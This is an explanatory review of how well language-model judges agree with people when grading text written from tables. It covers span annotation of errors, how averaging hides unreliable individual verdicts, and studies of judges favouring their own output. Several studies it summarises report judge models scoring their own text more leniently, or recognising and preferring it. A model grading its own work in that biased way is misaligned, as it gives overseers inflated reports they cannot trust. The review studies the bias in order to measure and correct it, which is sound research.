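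The two numbers in bold may have been swapped. Llama 3's few-shot column is the only one where consistency is higher than coherence. In the other five columns, coherence is at least 4.886 and consistency is at most 4.613. Swapping the two numbers back would make the column look like the rest, and the consistency scores would be 4.436, 4.547 and 4.527, which would match the description of small differences. It would also fit David's few-shot biography, which got 5 for coherence.

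The WikiBio results seem to contain a slip of the same kind. Iravani and Conrad report several versions of BLEU, which count progressively longer sequences of words. Long sequences match less often than short ones, so the score should fall from each version to the next. It does in 17 of the paper's 18 BLEU columns. The exception is Phi-3's zero-shot column for WikiBio, where BLEU3 is 0.230 and BLEU4 is 0.348. Swapping them would restore the usual order.

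None of this proves that the MaRDI numbers are swapped. Coherence could really have fallen, since a one-sentence biography has little to organise. Fluency also fell in the same column, to 2.747, which a swap would not explain. Llama 3 may have marked short, plain biographies down on both criteria, as it did with David's on fluency. There seems to be no corrected version to check against. *Tim Conrad*, an online bibliography of Conrad's work that runs to 2025, lists the study only as a 2024 preprint.

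If those two numbers are correct, Llama 3 gave its own few-shot biographies 5.000 for consistency and Phi-3's 4.493, a gap that fits what Iravani and Conrad saw when they read the biographies. If the numbers are swapped, Llama 3 gave 4.527 to its own biographies, which had few hallucinations, and 4.493 to Phi-3's, which still had many, so self-evaluation failed badly.

### What the readers did not count

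Iravani and Conrad's reading of the biographies is the best evidence that they improved, but they give no figures for it. They write that hallucinations on MaRDI fell significantly, without saying how many there were before or after. For the newer Wikipedia pages and ToTTo, they compared 10 randomly selected samples. The averages have no margins of error. The David example makes the improvement easy to believe, but without a count of hallucinations, we can't tell how much the consistency scores should have risen.

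*FreshTab* (2025) avoids this problem. It took 50 tables from each of its benchmarks, with texts by four models, and recruited people online to highlight errors word by word and label each one as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of Iravani and Conrad's judge, then did the same task with a prompt as close as possible to the human annotators' instructions. Under this scheme, an annotator could highlight David's "successful career" as not checkable, and comparing the annotations would show whether the model had marked it too.

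## How well do model judges agree with people about text written from tables?

When grading text that other models wrote from tables and similar data, model judges are fairly good at telling strong systems from weak ones. They are much less reliable at judging individual texts, and the published correlations with human ratings are often less solid than they look.

### True or false

Zhao and colleagues ran an early test in 2023 on LogicNLG, a dataset for writing sentences from tables using operations such as counting and comparing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each system-written sentence true or false, as human raters had. The models' prompt included two worked examples with step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

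Zhao and colleagues compared the model judges with four older automatic checkers by calculating each checker's system-level correlation with the human ratings. SP-Acc translates a sentence into a formal query and runs it on the table. The other three are smaller language models trained on TabFact, a collection of true and false statements about tables. The best of them starts from TAPEX, a model already trained on a large set of made-up database queries and their results.

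| Checker | Accuracy on TabFact | System-level correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| SP-Acc | 63.5% | 0.458 |
| NLI-Acc | 65.1% | 0.526 |
| TAPAS-Acc | 81.0% | 0.705 |
| TAPEX-Acc | 84.2% | 0.804 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0% | 0.787 |
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 0.816 |

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than the other judges did, even though it had not been trained on TabFact-style labels for the task. TAPEX did better on TabFact itself. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the trained checkers had overfitted to TabFact, whose false statements are rewritten versions of true ones. A text generator's real mistakes may look different.

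Zhao and colleagues left GPT-4's own sentences out of this comparison, so it doesn't involve self-evaluation. The eight remaining systems are far too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.816 from one of 0.804. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's correlation runs from about 0.26 to 0.97.

Such correlations can change a lot when recalculated from the paper's other tables, which give each trained checker's average score for the same eight systems. Correlating those averages with the human scores gives 0.71 for TAPEX, where the paper reports 0.804, and −0.02 for NLI-Acc, where it reports 0.526. The reported figures may come from a smaller sample of sentences.

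Most of that 0.71 also comes from the low score TAPEX gave one system, an older model called GPT2-C2F. People judged only 54% of GPT2-C2F's sentences faithful to their tables, compared with 71% to 83% for the other seven systems. Without GPT2-C2F, TAPEX's correlation with people drops to 0.07.

### Marking errors instead of giving a score

A true-or-false verdict works for a single sentence but not for a paragraph, which may contain one wrong claim and six right ones. With a score out of 5, it is unclear how much the wrong claim should lower the score. Many researchers now ask the judge to mark and label the wrong words instead, a method called span annotation.

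*Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) used four labels that several later studies, including FreshTab, adopted. The paper illustrates the labels with a made-up description of a Nokia phone. The phone's data list three colours and a 320 by 240 pixel display.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | The data contradict it | The display is 320 by 320 pixels |
| Not checkable | The data neither confirm nor contradict it | The phone is made in Finland |
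| Misleading | It gives a wrong impression in context | The phone comes in black (two other colours go unmentioned) |
| Other | Bad style or grammar, repetition, irrelevance | A remark that the data seem incomplete |

GPT-4 was the judge. For each error, it had to give a reason, copy the faulty words and choose a label, in that order. Kasner and Dušek had the impression that asking for the reason first made the annotations more precise. A program then found the copied words in the text so that GPT-4's annotations could be compared with human ones.

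This makes a judge easier to check, since anyone can look at a marked phrase and see whether it is an error. But the number of errors doesn't fully measure quality. Longer texts have more room for errors, and a text can be error-free because it reports one fact correctly and leaves out everything else.

Kasner and Dušek collected fresh data from public sources in five domains: weather, phones, ice hockey, health charts and Wikidata entries. GPT-3.5 and three open models with 7 billion parameters wrote texts from 100 test inputs per domain. A hundred crowd workers, each reading 20 texts, marked the errors. GPT-4 marked them too, for about a tenth of the cost. Kasner and Dušek excluded GPT-4 from the writing because models tend to favour their own output.

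These are the average numbers of errors per text:

| Writer | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.85 | 4.12 |
| Llama 2 | 3.18 | 3.90 |
| Zephyr | 2.58 | 3.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.39 | 2.42 |

In Kasner and Dušek's study, GPT-4 was stricter than the human judges but ranked the four models in the same order. In the first version of their paper, the correlation between human and GPT-4 error counts fell from 0.92 for averages over whole domains to 0.52 for individual texts and 0.25 for individual tokens. People and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of the tokens as errors, but only 5.9% of tokens got the same error label from both. Random marking at those rates would give a little under 2%, so the overlap is small but above chance.

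GPT-4 also marked more incorrect facts than people did and fewer uncheckable ones, whichever model wrote the text. In Mistral's texts, people found 1.12 uncheckable claims on average and GPT-4 found 0.54. This is a serious weakness for grading short biographies, where errors can be uncheckable claims like David's "successful career". In Kasner and Dušek's study, texts written from Wikidata entries, the closest of their domains to an infobox, averaged more than one uncheckable claim each and only about 0.1 incorrect ones.

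### Why averages hide bad verdicts

The drop from 0.92 to 0.52 is what one would expect from averaging. Suppose 10% of system A's texts and 40% of system B's are unfaithful, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 30% of texts, whether they are faithful or not. It will flag 34% of A's texts as unfaithful (7% correctly, 27% wrongly) and 46% of B's (28% correctly, 18% wrongly). With a thousand texts from each system, it will almost always rank A above B.

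The same judge would be of little use for finding A's bad texts. Of the 340 it flags, only 70 are unfaithful, and it misses another 30 unfaithful texts. Its random mistakes cancel out when its verdicts are averaged, but they still make individual verdicts unreliable.

Ranking A and B is so easy here because their rates are very different. If B's rate were 12%, the judge would flag 34.8% of its texts against 34% of A's, and a thousand texts wouldn't be enough to tell the systems apart reliably. Two prompts for the same model can easily have rates that close.

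Using more texts also doesn't help when the judge's mistakes depend on which system wrote the text. A judge that misses invented praise but catches wrong dates will overrate a system that invents praise and underrate one that misreads dates. So a high system-level correlation is reassuring only for systems that make roughly the same kinds of mistakes as the ones tested.

### Newer judges on the same five domains

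In the best recent test, Song and colleagues used Kasner and Dušek's data and error labels with two much stronger judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt is nearly the same but slightly more lenient. It tells the judge to ignore omissions, accept rounded or abbreviated values, and mark repetition once. Judging everything twice cost about $500, mostly because the inputs are long.

Song and colleagues first compared the judges with each other on texts from 14 systems. The correlations below are averaged over the five domains.

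| Level | All errors | Incorrect | Not checkable | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.582 | 0.618 | 0.490 | 0.169 |
| Text | 0.666 | 0.680 | 0.256 | 0.334 |
| System | 0.955 | 0.941 | 0.831 | 0.781 |

Here too, agreement is much higher for systems than for individual texts. The judges were also far less consistent about the two labels that need more interpretation. In 48 weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 20 claims as not checkable and 7 as misleading, while Gemini marked 1 as not checkable and 57 as misleading.

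Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so Song and colleagues also had people mark 240 texts. Four systems had written these texts from 12 inputs in each domain. All four systems were built on Qwen models, so they were unrelated to either judge. Three researchers from the project marked the texts because the task was too complicated for crowd workers.

The paper summarizes the agreement between people and GPT-5.1 as a system-level correlation above 0.90, but this holds in only three of the five domains. The table below gives the correlations and the average number of errors per text, calculated from the paper's counts.

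| Domain | Correlation, people and GPT-5.1 | Errors per text, people | Errors per text, GPT-5.1 | Errors per text, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.94 | 1.31 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Weather | 0.94 | 2.44 | 4.25 | 5.96 |
| Health charts | 0.90 | 1.46 | 2.02 | 2.25 |
| Wikidata | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| Ice hockey | 0.73 | 1.65 | 0.79 | 1.17 |

Each correlation is based on only four systems, so it would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none does. All five are clearly positive, which would be unlikely if GPT-5.1 were guessing, but the differences between domains may be due to chance.

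GPT-5.1 counted far more errors than people did in weather forecasts and far fewer in ice hockey reports, a difference that the correlations don't show. Most of the hockey gap comes from one small model trained on WebNLG. People found about 54 errors on average in its 12 match reports, more than the 38 GPT-5.1 found in all 48 reports by the four systems. Song and colleagues don't explain this gap. Because the difference between GPT-5.1 and people varies by domain, a count of one error per text from GPT-5.1 can't be read as one error by human standards without first checking the domain.

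The choice of texts may also have made the judge look more accurate than it is. Song and colleagues wanted examples of all four kinds of error, so they used GPT-5.1's annotations to pick the inputs. Errors that GPT-5.1 tends to miss are probably rarer in such a sample than in ordinary output.

Song and colleagues did not calculate how well GPT-5.1 agrees with people about individual texts, because they considered 12 texts per system in each domain too few for a stable result. The 0.666 measures only how well the judges agree with each other, not their accuracy.

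### When people disagree too

Some of the disagreement between judges and people reflects disagreement among people. Song and colleagues measured agreement among their three researchers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.37 for tokens, 0.58 for texts and 0.90 for systems, a rise much like the judges'. Trivial differences, such as whether to mark "5000 mAh" or "Li-Ion 5000 mAh", lower token-level agreement.

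At the system level, the researchers' agreement with each other (alpha) was 0.81 for incorrect facts, 0.50 for uncheckable claims and −0.07 for misleading ones. They had no shared idea of what counts as misleading, so their labels can't show whether a judge is right about it. GPT-5.1's correlation with them on this label ranged from −0.42 for weather to 0.94 for ice hockey.

Uncheckable claims are a harder case, because people agree about them to some extent and they are what most readers mean by hallucination. On Wikidata entries, the two judges' system-level correlation for this label was 0.93, while GPT-5.1's correlation with people was 0.40. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from four systems with few errors, but the gap is a reason to be wary of using a second model to validate the first.

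People also make plain mistakes. *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found that models and human annotators agreed moderately and made mistakes at a similar rate. A model judge's low correlation with people could therefore come from a poor judge, poor human annotations or both.

That result doesn't hold everywhere. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), none of the models agreed with people as well as two groups of people agreed with each other. GPT-4o marked 258 errors in one set of summaries and 298 in another, while the human groups marked between 144 and 176, which shows that a judge can look thorough because it marks too much. It often gave nonsensical reasons, and at most about a fifth of its marking overlapped with a human group's, even ignoring the labels. These texts were summaries and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the results are weak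 evidence about current judges of table-based text.

*OpeNLGauge* also annotates spans without a commercial judge, using either a group of large open-weight models working in two stages or one small model trained for the job. Its scores correlate with human judgments about as well as those of other leading metrics. It gives people who want to keep their tables on their own machines an alternative to having the model that wrote the text grade itself.

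### The same instructions for people and models

*The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of ordinary scores. It comes from a competition run by the Generation, Evaluation and Metrics (GEM) initiative, a group of language-generation researchers. Each input was a set of two to seven facts, such as Barack Obama's birth year, so it was closer to a short infobox than to a full table. Some inputs were true, some had the names swapped, and some were entirely fictional. A system or judge that relies on memorized facts about Obama will make mistakes on the last two kinds.

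People and models rated the texts from 1 to 7 on four criteria: no omissions, no additions, grammaticality and fluency. The English data included 8,280 texts and 62,756 human ratings. The model judges were o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of Llama 70B trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. Sedoc and colleagues gave them the same information as the human raters and averaged the four models' scores. All four are far behind the best current models, but their average should be steadier than any one judge's scores.

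People and the judges ranked the systems similarly. On inputs from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, the correlation between people's and judges' average scores for the seven systems was 0.93 for omissions and 0.90 for additions (both calculated from the published averages). The same two systems came last on both criteria. Again, much of the correlation comes from those two, because people scored them well below the other five.

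The judges' scores were higher and closer together. These are the fluency scores for texts written from Wikidata facts:

| System | People | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 6.06 | 6.97 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.83 | 6.84 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.67 | 6.94 |
| OSU CompLing | 5.16 | 6.83 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.89 | 6.49 |
| RDFpyrealb | 4.39 | 5.59 |

People separated all six systems, with a statistically significant difference between each one and the next. The judges agreed with people about the best system and the two worst, but not about the three in between. They preferred DCU-NLG-PBN to DipInfo-UniTo, while people preferred the reverse, and both differences were statistically significant, so more texts would not have fixed the disagreement. The judges also gave DipInfo-UniTo and OSU CompLing almost the same score, 6.84 and 6.83, although people rated them two-thirds of a point apart. A developer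 who replaced one of these two systems with the other would have made the writing noticeably better or worse but seen almost no change in the judges' scores.

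## Do models favour text they wrote themselves?

Some models favour their own text, and others underrate it. Early studies tended to overstate the favouritism, because good writing and poor judging can both look like bias. Iravani and Conrad suggested favouritism as one reason the marks Llama 3 gave its own biographies barely changed when the biographies improved. It could have contributed, but only under fairly specific conditions.

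### Deserved and undeserved marks

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a judge scoring its own outputs higher than other outputs that people consider equally good. Under this definition, a judge that scores its own outputs higher is not biased if people also consider them better.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, answer the same general instructions and then each judge which answers were better. A panel of three unrelated models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen preferred them 52.3% of the time and Llama 50.0%, so by the panel's standard Qwen underrated itself a little and Llama overrated itself by 4.5 percentage points. Without the panel, the difference between the two models' judgments would have made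 Qwen look slightly biased towards its own answers.

Chen and colleagues use this comparison as their measure:

self-preference = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the panel gives the same answers

The panel is a stand-in for true quality. On 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, the panel preferred the larger model's answer 66% of the time and people preferred it 63% of the time, though the panel and the people agreed on only 74 of the pairs. The panel is still good enough for measuring an average bias, because many of the disagreements cancel out.

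A panel can't reveal a bias that all its members share. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the consensus of several judges to correct each one. They acknowledge that if most judges favour long answers, the consensus will too. If every model on a panel overlooked invented praise in a biography, a judge that gave its own invented praise full marks would look unbiased.

Researchers can instead judge quality without relying on another model, by running generated code to see whether it works, comparing an answer with the known solution, or asking people. For table-to-text generation, usually only asking people is possible, which helps explain why most of the careful measurements come from other tasks.

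### Recognition and familiarity

Researchers have suspected that LLM judges favour their own text for almost as long as such judges have existed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues called this tendency "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from social psychology. Their data were limited and the differences small, so they couldn't determine whether the models had the bias.

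Panickssery and colleagues asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 score news summaries and also identify which ones they had written themselves. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could identify their own summaries to some extent without special training, and GPT-4 was clearly the best at it. The researchers report that all three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and also favoured their own most strongly over human ones.

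Panickssery and colleagues then trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries. Self-preference rose and fell with this ability, which suggests that recognition causes at least some of the preference. They also swapped the labels identifying who had written each summary, and for some models and datasets the judge's preference reversed.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler cause, which is that models prefer familiar text, whether or not it is their own. They measured familiarity using perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to each token and is lower when the text is less surprising to the model. A model's own text normally has low perplexity because the model writes by picking tokens it considers likely. They measured self-preference in eight models and found it especially high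 in GPT-4. The models also gave higher marks than people did to low-perplexity text, whether or not the models had written it.

If recognition causes the bias, only text that the judge identifies as its own should benefit. Familiarity may also give some of the benefit to text from related models and to any other text in a style that the judge would have used.

### When a bad judge looks like a biased one

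*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with correct answers to separate deserved preference from bias. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was deserved because their answers were better. The harmful cases, in which a judge preferred its own wrong answer, occurred mostly on questions the judge was bad at answering.

A judge that can't answer a question may not be able to grade answers to it either. If it picks between two answers at random, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time, even with no preference for its own text.

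Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than another model's and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse, and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for that one. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

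These are some of their results, with the middle column calculated from the other two:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, programming | 38.7% | 29.7% | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice exam questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
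| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The tiny Qwen model is the clearest case. It had an extreme self-preference score of 41.7 points in Chen and colleagues' study, but Roytburg and colleagues' figures suggest that it was choosing almost at random. Chen and colleagues compared its answers with those of a Llama model more than a hundred times its size, so random choices would have given its answers far more wins than they deserved.

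Across 37,448 comparisons with 16 models, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. On the collections of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less than those of other models.

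Those negative numbers are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and two summaries can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. The positive results that remained after the control are more convincing. Llama 3.3's 23.3 points come from only 58 exam questions, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Criteria that leave no room for taste

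One might hope that strict criteria would remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with yes-or-no criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas or whether a piece of code passes a particular test. They looked only at criteria that the text had failed, and calculated

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

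A judge that is equally lenient towards everyone gets a ratio of 1, however lenient it is.

On instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The bias was stronger on code, where GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. That figure makes the bias look worse than it is, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly and so presumably passed very few of the other models' failures. Dividing by a very small share gives a large ratio. But the difficulty of spotting its own mistakes doesn't fully explain GPT-5's result. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, its ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

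They also used medical chat answers, with criteria that included matters of opinion such as tone. The reference for these answers was a majority vote of five judges from different model families. After each judge's general leniency was subtracted, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. On code, Llama 4 Maverick was 34% more likely to pass its own failures than those of unrelated models, but on the medical answers it was 29% less likely. The direction of a single judge's bias can therefore change with the task.

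Self-preference was also much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they scored one answer at a time. Most of the other studies in this section use the two-answer format, so they probably overstate the problem for G-Eval, where the judge sees only one text.

### Judges that underrate themselves

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models judge pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and a pair qualified if the two answers' average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. The baseline was how often the judge picked a given answer in pairs that didn't include one of its own answers.

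| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Eight of the models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three did neither to a noticeable degree.

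These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini being right about which answers are equally good. If both overrate Claude's answers, for example, Claude will look biased against itself even when it judges correctly. On cases that Yang and colleagues chose for their difficulty, three experts grouped answers by quality and agreed with the two models' classification of pairs 79.8% of the time. The classification is therefore decent, but it could still contain this kind of error.

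Zhang and colleagues compared each judge's rating of its own answers with the other judges' average and found a similar spread. On one set of difficult prompts, GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the other judges did, and GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher.

Unlike the studies that found underrating, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. The result held after adjusting for presentation order and for how generous each judge was in general.

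Llama 3.3 matters most for table-to-text generation because it is the judge *FreshTab* uses. It was biased against its own output on general instructions, in favour of it on exam questions, and roughly neutral on maths, so no single figure for its self-preference can be applied to tables.

### Telling the judge who wrote the text

The judges discussed so far had to infer who wrote the text, if they could. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the prompt names an author. To rule out the effect of writing style, they had models select from fixed sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences, 30 times over, and the same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

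Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Most of this was deserved, since other judges also tended to score those selections highly. Chae and colleagues then controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference after these adjustments was 0.003 points.

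Then they added a label attributing each selection either to the judge itself or to another language model. Half of the labels were false. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, while the true source made a difference of only 0.02 points. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own. Compared with their scores without labels, six of them scored selections higher when labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another model's.

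The effect was smaller and less uniform for full research proposals. The label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing which model had written an answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. A model's name may have a different effect from the phrase "your own", since a judge also has to connect the name with itself.

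Asking a model to check "your description" of a table adds a possible source of bias for no benefit. Grading in the same conversation in which the model wrote the text might do the same. G-Eval's prompts don't mention the text's author.

Chae and colleagues see their results as evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference. Each model had recognisable habits in what it selected, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet the judges didn't favour them. This argument is only partly convincing, because perplexity is a property of wording, and the wording here was the same for every model.

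Wording seems to affect self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both competitors' answers in the same lively style, the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference correlates with a model's ability to recognise its own text and with text length, and less strongly with perplexity. The cause may well differ between models.

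### Llama, Gemma and Qwen as judges of table text

*FreshTab* is the most direct evidence on self-preference in table-to-text generation. It builds test sets from Wikipedia tables that are newer than the models' training data, so a model can't have memorised them. In the published experiments, six open models wrote five one-sentence claims about each table. A claim could be as simple as naming a country's qualifying group, or could require counting, ranking or comparing. The models chose which operation to use unless the prompt specified one, as it did in one of the two set-ups.

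People checked the claims made by four of the models, and Llama 3.3 70B's judgments correlated with theirs at 0.53 across all models and datasets. This correlation is moderate, but far higher than those of the older checkers TAPEX (0.11) and TAPAS (0.12).

*FreshTab* also compares several judges on an older set of tables, called LoTNLG. These are the correlations with human judgments for each combination of judge and writer, with a judge's own text in bold:

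| Writer | Gemma as judge | Llama as judge | Qwen as judge | Mistral as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | **0.82** | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Llama | 0.52 | **0.56** | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | 0.61 | 0.61 | **0.42** | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The paper calls Llama the judge with the second-highest correlation "but without self-bias", presumably in contrast to Gemma. Llama's scores did agree with people's about as well on its own text (0.56) as on the others' (0.46 to 0.61), and the same is true of Qwen. Gemma's agreement with people was 0.82 on its own text but only 0.43 to 0.61 on the rest.

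However, these numbers can't show whether a judge favours its own text, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are on average. If Llama had added the same amount to every score for its own text, its correlation would still be 0.56. Gemma's 0.82 means only that it was better at judging its own claims, perhaps because it wrote more simple claims than the other models, and those are easier to check. Without the judges' own texts, Llama's average correlation is 0.54 and Gemma's is 0.52, so they were about equally good at judging other models' text.

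Detecting favouritism requires comparing the level of the scores. The figures below are for *FreshTab*'s English set with an even mix of topics. The first column gives the share of claims that human annotators did not mark as incorrect or misleading, two labels they sometimes used interchangeably. The other columns give the factuality scores that Llama assigned.

| Writer | People | Llama's score, operation chosen by the writer | Llama's score, operation given in the prompt |
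|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.0 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 68.4 | 71.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.6 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.0 | 65.8 | 69.1 |

Llama ranked itself first in both set-ups, while people ranked it third of four. It scored its own claims about 12 points higher than people did, and the other three models' claims 4 to 6 points higher on average. It therefore overrated its own text by roughly 7 points more than it overrated the others'. Pombal and colleagues used the same calculation for the medical answers, with reference judges instead of people.

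The bonus may not be real, though. Llama scored claims about all 200 tables, but people checked claims about only 50, none with very wide headers. They checked 250 claims per model, too few to measure a difference of a few points reliably. People found 86 errors of the two kinds in Llama's text, 79 in DeepSeek's and 75 in Gemma's, and gaps that small could easily be due to chance. If only the errors labelled incorrect count, Llama moves up to second place and the bonus shrinks to about 4 points.

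DeepSeek's position is also uncertain, because 7 to 10% of its outputs on these tables were empty. If Llama's scores count empty outputs as failures, DeepSeek's claims were better than its score suggests. DeepSeek's model is also a version of Llama 70B, so its scores only partly show how Llama grades text from an unrelated model.

Human checkers placed Llama third on all three sets they checked, so its ranking doesn't depend on a single set of 50 tables. Across the three sets, about 37% of its claims were incorrect or misleading, compared with about 31% for both Gemma and DeepSeek and 39% for Qwen. Llama therefore probably doesn't deserve first place. But it didn't always rank itself first. When the models writing the text chose their own operations, Llama ranked Gemma first in German, French and Russian.

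A modest self-preference is therefore likely but not certain. Scores from Llama for the same 50 tables that people checked would do much to settle the question.

### When a bonus can hide an improvement

If the bonus is real, it would matter a great deal for choosing between Llama and Gemma as a writer, since 7 points is more than the difference between them. But in a comparison of two prompts for Llama, a constant bonus cancels out of Spiliopoulou and colleagues' equation, as long as the top of the scale doesn't cap either score.

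Suppose the texts from a zero-shot prompt deserve marks of 3, 4 and 5 in equal numbers, while a third of those from a few-shot prompt deserve a 4 and the rest deserve a 5.

| Bonus for own text | Zero-shot average | Few-shot average | Visible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

A one-point bonus hides half of the improvement, and a two-point bonus hides all of it. Constant leniency can therefore make self-grades useless, but one can tell when this happens because the marks cluster at the top of the scale.

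A bonus that varies with the text can also hide an improvement lower down the scale. Familiarity could produce such a bonus. In a zero-shot text the model writes in its default style, and worked examples pull it towards somebody else's. If the judge scores familiar text higher, it may add half a point to the zero-shot version and nothing to the few-shot version, which would cancel out a half-point improvement from the examples. Nobody seems to have tested this on table-to-text generation.

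The bonus might also be largest for the worst texts. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found harmful self-preference mainly where the model itself had done badly. Such a judge would raise its scores for faulty texts but not for good ones, which would narrow the gap between them. Missing the faults would have the same effect on the scores, and Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that this is usually the better explanation.

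Self-preference of the size found in these studies is also probably too small to explain the 5 that Llama 3 gave the zero-shot biography of David the researcher. A bonus of 7 points out of 100 corresponds to about 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and even Gemma 3 4B's 10.9 points correspond to less than half a point. That is enough to hide small differences between texts that are already close to a 5. But most of the biography had no basis in the table, so it deserved perhaps a 2 for consistency, three points below the score it received.

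## Can a model see the errors it made in reading a table?

A model can catch some of its own errors, especially those it could find by rechecking one cell. It is much less likely to catch an error that comes from a repeatable misreading of the table, because it can misread the table the same way when it grades. This is one way to understand Iravani and Conrad's other suggestion, that Llama 3 fails to connect the text with the table. It doesn't explain every undeserved 5, because invented praise isn't a misreading, and judges seem to miss it for a different reason.

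### The same misreading twice

Here is a small made-up table about racing drivers:

| Driver | Starts | Podiums | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Lind | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| Moreau | 14 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose a model writes "Costa has the most wins, with nine" when the right answer is Lind, with five. Costa's row in the flattened table is `Costa | 18 | 9 | 3`, and the model mistook the nine podiums for wins. To grade the sentence, it has to work out again which column is which. If it makes the same mistake, it counts nine wins for Costa, seven for Lind and six for Moreau, and gives the sentence full marks.

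Some errors don't repeat. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it might read the columns correctly and still write the wrong name. A second reading would probably expose the mistake.

Some of the misreadings in *FreshTab* look like ones a model could repeat when grading its own output. One model wrote that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival, but the table listed only *Bird*'s awards. A judge that also assumes the table lists all the festival's awards will not catch the error.

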